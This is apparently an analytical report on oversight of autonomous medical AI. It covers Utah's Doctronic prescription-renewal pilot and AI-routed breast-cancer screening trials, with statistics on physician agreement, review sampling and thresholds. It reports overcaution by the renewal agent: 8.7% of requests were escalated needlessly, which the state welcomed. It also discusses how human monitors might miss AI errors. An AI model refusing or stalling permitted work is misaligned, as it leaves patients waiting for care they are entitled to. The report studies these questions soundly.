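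The agent must escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing a problem, or when the case's complexity exceeds preset safety thresholds. The contract doesn't specify those thresholds. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also refer it to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic promises immediate attention for urgent cases, but the contract sets no time limit for the others, so a patient who is low on tablets could run out while waiting.

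Some limits apply no matter how confident the agent is. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only medicines on a list of about 190. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

### Three phases without pass marks

Human review shrinks as more patients use the service:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures introduced |
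|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Agent's approval rate, physician agreement, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

In phase three, Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the whole system every year.

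In phase two, physicians still see every renewal, but the patient may already be taking the medicine by then. If a reviewer decides that a 90-day supply was a mistake, someone has to reach the patient and stop the medicine.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure but not the results it must achieve. For example, it sets no minimum rate of agreement. State officials wrote in an April 2026 letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two can start, but they didn't define consistent safety. Several of the measures also have little to do with safety. The agent could renew the wrong drugs and still approve most requests, transmit them all successfully and satisfy its customers.

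Accounts also differ on whether the first 250 physician reviews are counted per drug class or in total. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. The contract requires review of the first 250 patients processed through the system and doesn't mention classes, so the count is a total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a separate count for each would have required at least 2,250 reviews. A total of 250 patients gives about 28 per class on average if each patient renews one drug, and probably far fewer in the less common classes.

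That could leave very little evidence about the drugs with the most serious side effects. The list includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. If 3% of the patients took one of them, phase one would include seven or eight such patients.

Accounts of phase two also differ. About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check a 10% sample in that phase. The contract and the state's April letter say that physicians review every renewal in phase two. The plan may have changed, since the office's director can amend it in writing, or the article may have combined phases two and three.

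### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's main evidence at the start came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal, attached to the contract, cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study co-written by both of the company's founders. The study compared Doctronic's system with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with theirs in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the system's better in 36.1% of them.

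The figure for treatment may be high partly because different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. It is also weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still right for them.

The state published the pilot's own results in May 2026, covering the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. As shares of all requests:

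| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 8.7% |

Physicians therefore agreed with the agent on 84.8% of requests. An agent that recommended every renewal without asking any questions would have agreed with them on about 74%, assuming that physicians would have renewed the cases where they found the agent overcautious. Much of the agreement is due to most renewals being routine. Comparing approval rates alone would have been misleading, because the agent approved 72% of requests and physicians would have approved about 74%, yet they disagreed on 15%.

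The 8.7% are probably unnecessary escalations, and the 6.5% may be missed ones. The state's AI office accepted the unnecessary escalations, writing in its data sheet, "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome." Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

Tuning the agent to escalate fewer cases may make physicians less likely to agree with its recommendations. Suppose a looser setting led it to recommend renewal for all the cases it had escalated unnecessarily, but also for a quarter of those it had rightly escalated. It would then recommend renewal for 85.5% of requests, and physicians would agree with about 87% of those recommendations instead of 91%. The phase-one results would also describe a version of the agent that was no longer in use. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello,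 a health-policy scholar at Stanford, warned of a related problem, "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but their employer needs good agreement figures to leave phase one. They also reviewed the agent's recommendations rather than deciding from scratch, so automation bias could have affected their judgments. Lonkar's check, which uses requests with a known reason for refusal, would help measure that bias.

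Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. Under the contract, phase one covers 250 patients, and the pilot was still in phase one about two months after the published data ended. The results therefore probably come from 250 patients or fewer, though the state could have extended the phase. With 250 requests, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 94%.

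### How a second physician turned 91% into 97%

When the first physician wanted more information before accepting a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

This way of counting can only raise the agreement rate. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91. The second looked at the other nine and accepted six, which makes 97. Nobody took a second look at the 91, so the second physician had no chance to find a mistake there. In general, if the first physician accepts a share $a$ and the second accepts a share $b$ of the rest, the combined rate is

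$$a + (1-a)\,b,$$

which is never below $a$.

A stricter count would require both physicians to accept a renewal. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91 accepted renewals and objected to 9% of them, both would have accepted about 83 of the 100. The figure for the same renewals could then be 83%, 91% or 97%, depending on the counting rule. One approval may reasonably be enough for a routine antihistamine, but if one physician wants a kidney test for a patient on a blood thinner, that seems more like a reason to wait.

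The second review shows that physicians disagree with each other. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, undated slides for the state's medical board, the AI office stated that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other, but it gave no figures. To test this claim, two physicians would have to review the same requests independently, including the easy ones. The second reviews that Fierce Healthcare describes don't test it because they covered only disputed cases, in which the second physician sided with the first only about a third of the time. Even if the claim is true, it could mean either that the agent is as good as a physician or that physicians judge inconsistently when they have so little information.

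These figures also give a rough idea of when it is worth reviewing a renewal before it goes out. If every objection by the first physician was correct, review fixes nine renewals in 100, so it is worthwhile when preventing one wrong renewal is worth more than about 11 reviews. If only the three objections that the second physician shared were correct, the threshold rises to about 33 reviews. Preventing an unneeded repeat of loratadine, an allergy drug, may well be worth less than that. Catching the signs of a bleed in someone on apixaban is worth vastly more, so it is hard to see why both drugs should leave phase one on the same day.

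### What 250 patients can prove

About three months after launch, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These findings come from the state's page for the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

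Suppose that the whole of phase one passes without serious harm. If each patient has a probability $q$ of serious harm, the chance of seeing none among 250 patients is $(1-q)^{250}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 1.2\%.$$

If none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,200 of every 100,000 patients would be seriously harmed. The real rate is very likely much lower, but 250 patients are too few to show this. With only 28 patients in one class of medicine, the same result would rule out only rates above about 10%.

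If phase two also passes without serious harm, the combined 1,250 patients will lower the upper limit on the rate of serious harm to about 0.24%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients with no such harm. A clean phase one is also weaker evidence about the agent alone than these numbers suggest, because a physician was there to stop its mistakes before they reached patients. Phase two is the first test of the agent without that protection.

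Small samples are equally weak evidence when the test is how often the AI and physicians agree. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. If Nolla had to reach 95% agreement on those 100 to move past this stage, how often would a system pass?

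| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 |
|---|---|
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

With 100 cases and a 95% pass mark, a 92% system would pass nearly one time in five, and a system that exactly meets the standard would fail more than a third of the time. With 1,000 cases, the 92% system would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. A regulator limited to 100 cases could demand a higher score, but then more systems that were good enough would fail. The regulator would also need to specify how approvals are counted, because at 95% Doctronic would fail if only the first physician's judgment counted and pass if approval from either of two physicians were enough.

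In phase three, reviewers checking a sample of renewals have to find mistakes that nobody else noticed. Suppose the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are wrong. A random sample of 10% has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 5% has a 40% chance. The reviewer then has to recognise the mistake. Checking more renewals of high-risk drugs and fewer of allergy tablets would make better use of the same number of reviews, though the contract doesn't require it.

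### What neither the agent nor the reviewer could see

In phase one, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the agent had gathered. The agent generally works without the patient's full medical record, so a physician and the agent could agree while both lacked a crucial fact.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this in its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets, but it can't reliably show that her kidneys have got worse, that a specialist stopped the drug last month, or that a new diagnosis makes the drug dangerous for her. She may not mention these things, or may not know about them.

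The memo argues that ordinary renewals, too, often happen with little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without asking the prescriber. But the memo concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Past records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

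The office considered requiring Doctronic to either retrieve each patient's record or arrange a free telehealth appointment. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two, and that Doctronic record the reasons patients give for declining.

One of its reasons is questionable. The memo says that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. The memo itself describes kidney results as relevant to metformin and includes thyroid tests among the information that Surescripts lacks. Later in the memo, the office proposes that patients on certain other listed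 drugs have laboratory results on file.

Those proposals amount to a better escalation path, because they replace a general instruction to escalate complex cases with specific rules:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, symptoms of a possible brain haemorrhage, painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. Any yes would go to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that.
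- The agent could not renew short courses of steroids at all. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.
- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list, and by the same reasoning so would similar drugs.

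None of these rules depends on how confident the agent is, which suits rare, serious problems that phase one is too small to test.

### The dispute over removing the physician

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its main medical argument was that every refill needs a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

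The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main argument, which applies most strongly to phases two and three, when no physician reviews a renewal before the patient gets the medicine.

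The underlying disagreement is over what the agent replaces. The board compared it with a careful physician who reassesses the patient each time, while the AI office's May memo compared it with the hurried renewals that many patients actually get, or with no renewal at all. The pilot's published results can't settle this because they contain no comparison group. A useful comparison group would be similar patients who renewed through their usual clinic, followed for long enough to count missed doses, bad reactions and hospital visits. At launch, the state promised to track whether patients got refills on time and took them, along with safety and cost (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). Three months in, it acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, since most of those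 measurements were part of later phases.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made a more precise objection in a June letter to the board, arguing that agreement between the agent and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe to work alone. It also raised automation bias and cited the renewals that reviewers had questioned as a reason to keep physicians involved. Before any renewal goes out without a physician's approval, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including on whether the agent misses significant problems and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. A pilot in which physicians check everything could meet only part of this demanding standard. Still, outside physicians could start now by judging a sample of requests with the full medical record but without seeing the agent's answer.

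Responsibility for mistakes was unclear too. The contract protects a Doctronic clinician from professional discipline for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the agent, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. A clinician's name on the prescription therefore does not prove that anyone reviewed it. Patients keep their right to sue the company, but Doctronic's public terms of service said it could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

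The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board discussed a working group with the AI office on 18 June. At the meeting, a representative of the national federation of state medical boards said that its guidance covered AI as a tool to assist clinicians, not AI working on its own. Board member James Sutton objected that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, later told Fierce Healthcare that the joint working group was in place.

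### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from Stanford, expected the pilot to "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine. The pilot has moved more slowly, and Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months in. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos* (2026), a second-hand account from a Hungarian news site, reported that a physician was still approving every renewal.

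The state has started an independent evaluation and listed outside validation of Doctronic's data among its improvements to the pilot. Neither the state's slides nor Fierce Healthcare's report includes results from the evaluation. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list, presumably including flecainide.

It is less clear whether Doctronic still has permission. The contract ran for 12 months from the last signature, on 24 October 2025, and allowed one extension of up to a year if the company asked at least 30 days before the end. HealthDay's report came out after that date but doesn't mention an extension.

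The dispute has had some effect on newer pilots. Nolla met the licensing board before it received approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. This partly addresses the problem of a company's own staff reviewing its work. Nolla's agent does more than Doctronic's, since it chooses a first treatment from photographs and a medical history, but it can prescribe only eight acne medicines, all applied to the skin. After the first 100 patients, a physician reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they have been sent, and then at least 10% of prescriptions monthly.

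Utah has also approved August AI, which would renew medicines for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would offer virtual pelvic-floor therapy. Both need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients won't be enough. The AI office has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

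## Breast-cancer screening: AI scores that decide how many radiologists read a scan

Utah's contract with Doctronic listed what to measure but set no pass marks. In Sweden, researchers testing AI in breast-cancer screening set pass marks in advance, then followed more than 100,000 women for at least two years. Their software is a routing system rather than an agent. It decides how many radiologists read a woman's scan, but never whether she needs more tests. It is relevant to escalation because the researchers tested its thresholds on patients' outcomes, whereas most of the evidence from Utah measures physicians' agreement with the agent.

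### From two readers to a score

Double reading, in which two radiologists look at every mammogram (a breast X-ray), is standard in European screening programmes. In Germany the two work independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Two readers still miss many cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

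Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Finding each extra cancer therefore takes roughly 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Their own study, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), is a randomised trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it:

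| Score | Share of scans | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 7% | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Scans scoring above about 9.8, which made up 1.2% of the total, carried an extra warning. Radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Two radiologists read the scan as usual when the software failed to produce a score, which happened for fewer than 1% of scans.

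Readers saw the score from the start but switched on the marks only after looking at the scan themselves. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, so they tried to make use of automation bias, which is usually something to guard against. They expected readers to be more alert when they knew cancer was likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare.

### What happened to the women in MASAI

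A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers detected, the false alarms and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

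| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. Plain accuracy would be useless here because a programme that cleared every woman would score over 99%, higher than the 98.4% each group scores if false alarms and interval cancers both count as errors.

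The researchers could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in normal practice. The AI group's rate over the whole trial was 6.4 per 1,000, 29% higher than the control group's. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and raised only seven more false alarms than those in the control group. Of the 76 extra cancers found, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would have. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group, 31 against 40. This could be chance, but it is worth watching because these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram.

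The main test was whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers than double reading. The protocol allowed a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval running from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore passed narrowly, but the trial doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. Even *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that favours AI-supported reading, calls the reduction non-significant.

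The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of only 11, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. The AI group therefore had about 420 known cancers and the control group 355, although random assignment should have given them similar numbers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Screening with AI probably also found some cancers earlier that a later screening would have caught, and it might have found others that would never have caused harm, leading to unnecessary treatment. If the AI group had 355 cancers that mattered and screening missed 82 of them, its sensitivity would be about 77%. Later screening rounds should help to separate these explanations, because earlier detection leaves fewer cancers to find.

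The radiologists often disagreed with the extra warning. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 490 had scans with the warning. Radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms down. Their analysis came too early to count interval cancers among the 301 women who were not recalled.

MASAI removed the second reader from most scans and also gave the remaining reader AI scores and marks. Removing a reader should by itself lower detection, so the scores and marks presumably more than made up for it. A programme that copied the routing without the marks couldn't expect the same results. Radiologists at one centre read all the scans, which came from one make of scanner, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

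### "Normal" tags and a safety net in Germany

PRAIM tested a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites. At least one of the two radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of the women, and neither did for the other 201,079.

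The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged the 57% of scans it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, the radiologist first read the scan without help, and a "safety net" alert appeared only if she judged it unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject it.

| Safety net in the AI group | Scans |
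|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared, because the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. When they accepted one and the woman was recalled, she had cancer 38% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other reader might have spotted some of them. The 1,156 rejections may have spared women needless tests or left cancers undetected. Only two or three years of follow-up can show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

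PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the "normal" scans in it and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom feature. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and adjust for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal. The adjustment made a large difference:

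| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The main finding, that AI support found more cancers without more recalls, therefore depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested it in several ways and got similar results. A bigger worry is that about 60% of the extra cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ. The rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were invasive.

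The "normal" tag may also have affected how carefully radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the software rated normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 0.23 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but so might chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women whose scans were rated normal, which doesn't fit with the tag making them careless.

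### Choosing a cut-off from past cases

Vara's two triggers come from decision referral, a method that Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Vara funded the study. The AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the others to a radiologist, so the method needs two thresholds.

To choose the two thresholds, Leibig and colleagues ran their model on past scans with known results that they had kept out of its training. They set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of cancers, such as 97%, scored above it, and the upper one so that a chosen share of healthy women, such as 98%, scored below it. They then calculated the sensitivity and specificity of the whole system, using the AI's answer for scores outside the thresholds and the radiologist's recorded answer for scores between them. They repeated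 this for other pairs, picked the pair with the best trade-off, and tested it on new scans.

These results come from two screening sites whose scans were not used to develop the model. In the last three rows, the upper threshold stays the same and only the lower one changes.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
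| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, lower threshold keeps 99% of cancers | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| Both, lower threshold keeps 97% of cancers | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, lower threshold keeps 95% of cancers | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combination at the 97% setting was better on both. This complementarity arose because the AI outperformed radiologists on the scans it was confident about. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, but in PRAIM they rejected half the alerts.

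CoDoC (2023) compares the AI and the clinician more directly, using the AI's score, the clinician's own decision and the true result for each past case. It learns the range of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and refers new cases in that range to a clinician. Suppose that, on past scans with middling scores, clinicians were right 88% of the time and the AI 78%, while on scans with very low scores clinicians were right 97% of the time and the AI 99%. New scans with middling scores would go to a clinician, and the AI would decide the very low ones. CoDoC is a form of learning to defer that works with an already trained AI model. It works only if the records include both judgments on the same cases, because otherwise one side might seem more accurate just because it had easier cases.

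Both methods are now a few years old. PRAIM tried decision referral on real patients, but radiologists still read every scan. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes CoDoC and a newer system that also combines AI and radiologists' judgments, but to grade liver scarring. In tests, the newer system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%, but according to the paper, it is still unclear when doctors can rely on AI alone.

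Later work found that a cut-off can go out of date when the software is updated or moved to a new place. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of a model that scores scans from 1 to 10. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 45.0% and 44.5%. After such an update, the same rule of sending every 10 to two readers would cover a different mix of cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography AI on live scans in Britain's National Health Service had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

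### Moving the cut-off on 1,000 scans

Lång and colleagues report how many scans and cancers fell into each score band, so different cut-offs can be compared. Out of every 1,000 scans, about 768 scored 1–7, 160 scored 8–9 and 72 scored 10. Radiologists found on average 0.15, 0.76 and 5.24 cancers in these three groups, respectively. The table is based on the assumption that one reader finds 87% of the cancers that two would find, as in the German data that Leibig and colleagues used. It leaves out consensus meetings and counts a cancer as missed only if two readers with AI support would have found it.

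| Rule | Readings | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every scan | 2,000 | 0 |
| Two for scores 8–10, one for the rest | 1,232 | 0.02 |
| Two for score 10, one for the rest (MASAI) | 1,072 | 0.14 |
| One reader for every scan | 1,000 | 0.82 |
| Two for score 10, one for 8–9, none for 1–7 | 305 | 0.29 |
| Two for score 10, none for the rest | 145 | 1.04 |

Lowering the cut-off for a second reader from 10 to 8 adds 160 readings and finds 0.11 more cancers, or one for every 1,400 extra readings. Double reading all the other scans as well takes about 34,000 extra readings for each additional cancer found. By the threshold formula, the first change is worthwhile if missing a cancer is worse than doing 1,400 extra readings, and the second only if it is worse than doing 34,000.

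MASAI's rule may not make the best use of the readings it requires. A second reading of scans scored 8–9 would find over three times as many cancers per reading as the first reading of scans scored 1–7, which finds about one cancer per 5,000 readings. A programme with a fixed number of readings could find more cancers by moving some readings from scans scored 1–7 to scans scored 8–9, but then no radiologist would see some women's scans.

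The number of false alarms also depends on the cut-off. If radiologists read no scans scoring below 10, up to 10 women per 1,000 would be spared a needless recall, about two-thirds of the total. But some of those women had reported a lump or another symptom and would need an examination whatever their score.

The 87% is the weakest part of this calculation because it is an average over all cancers and comes from radiologists working without AI. Cancers in low-scoring scans are probably also harder for people to see, so a second reader might add more there than the table shows.

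### What counts as a missed cancer

MASAI, PRAIM and the German simulation all used laboratory examination of tissue to confirm cancers. But a woman normally has a biopsy only if radiologists recall her. If they clear her, nobody checks the decision unless a cancer appears later, so screening has a version of the selective-labels problem.

Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers found by screening. By that standard, double reading has a sensitivity of 100%, and the AI gets no credit for spotting a cancer that both readers missed. Other studies also count cancers diagnosed after the screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* reviewed six studies that reported error rates. Two counted only screen-detected cancers, and four also included interval cancers over 12 or 24 months.

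The choice of standard strongly affects how accurate people appear. One radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% in the German simulation, while the first reader in the British study had 43.7%. They were different radiologists in different countries, but most of the gap probably comes from the standard, because the British researchers followed women for 39 months and so counted cancers that were too small to see on the original scan, or absent from it. Google's AI scored 54.1% by the same standard, which looks poor beside Leibig's 84.6% but was better than the first reader's score.

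A consensus conference decides who needs more tests, so a programme can use its decisions as a standard for measuring how often AI creates extra work. But those decisions are human judgments, so matching them shows agreement with the conference rather than accuracy.

Interval cancers come closest to measuring the harm that screening should prevent, but many aren't reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, even in hindsight, saw no sign of cancer in 69%. If the same share applied in MASAI, about 0.55 of the control group's 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women would have been visible at screening. The protocol's 20% allowance, or 0.35 per 1,000, would then have permitted a 64% rise in missed visible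 cancers.

### Leaving low-risk scans unread

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI and PRAIM, so neither study measured the effect of leaving low-risk scans unread. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this for the scans tagged "normal". The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, instead of 17.6% more, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower. This estimate excludes the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans after seeing the tag. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36.

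ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared AI and radiologists on the same scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. It would also have recalled 1.55% of women instead of 2.93%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. But radiologists read those scans too, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The same review reports that in Dahlblom (2023), which used AI as a gatekeeper for the human readers, detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women, a statistically significant loss.

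A trial of MASAI's size might not detect the harm from leaving low-risk scans unread. Based on the Swedish figures, leaving scores 1–7 unread would miss about 0.15 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists now find. Even if all of them were later found as interval cancers, the interval-cancer rate would rise by only about 9%, well within the 20% allowance. For every 100,000 women, that would mean 15 delayed diagnoses and about 77,000 fewer readings. A trial can provide these numbers, but somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the software keeps working as it did in the trial. If an update or a new scanner made it score cancers too low, no radiologist would be reading those scans to notice the error.

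According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, some programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the British trial covers 700,000 women at 30 sites and tests whether software can replace the second reader. One radiologist would still read every scan under that design.

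Replacing a reader with AI can also shift some work to consensus meetings. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated this replacement on 122,969 past examinations, with the AI set to flag as many scans as a radiologist did on average. The share of scans sent to a consensus meeting rose from 8.8% to 10.4%, while cancers found fell slightly, from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000.

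## Bail decisions and child-welfare screening

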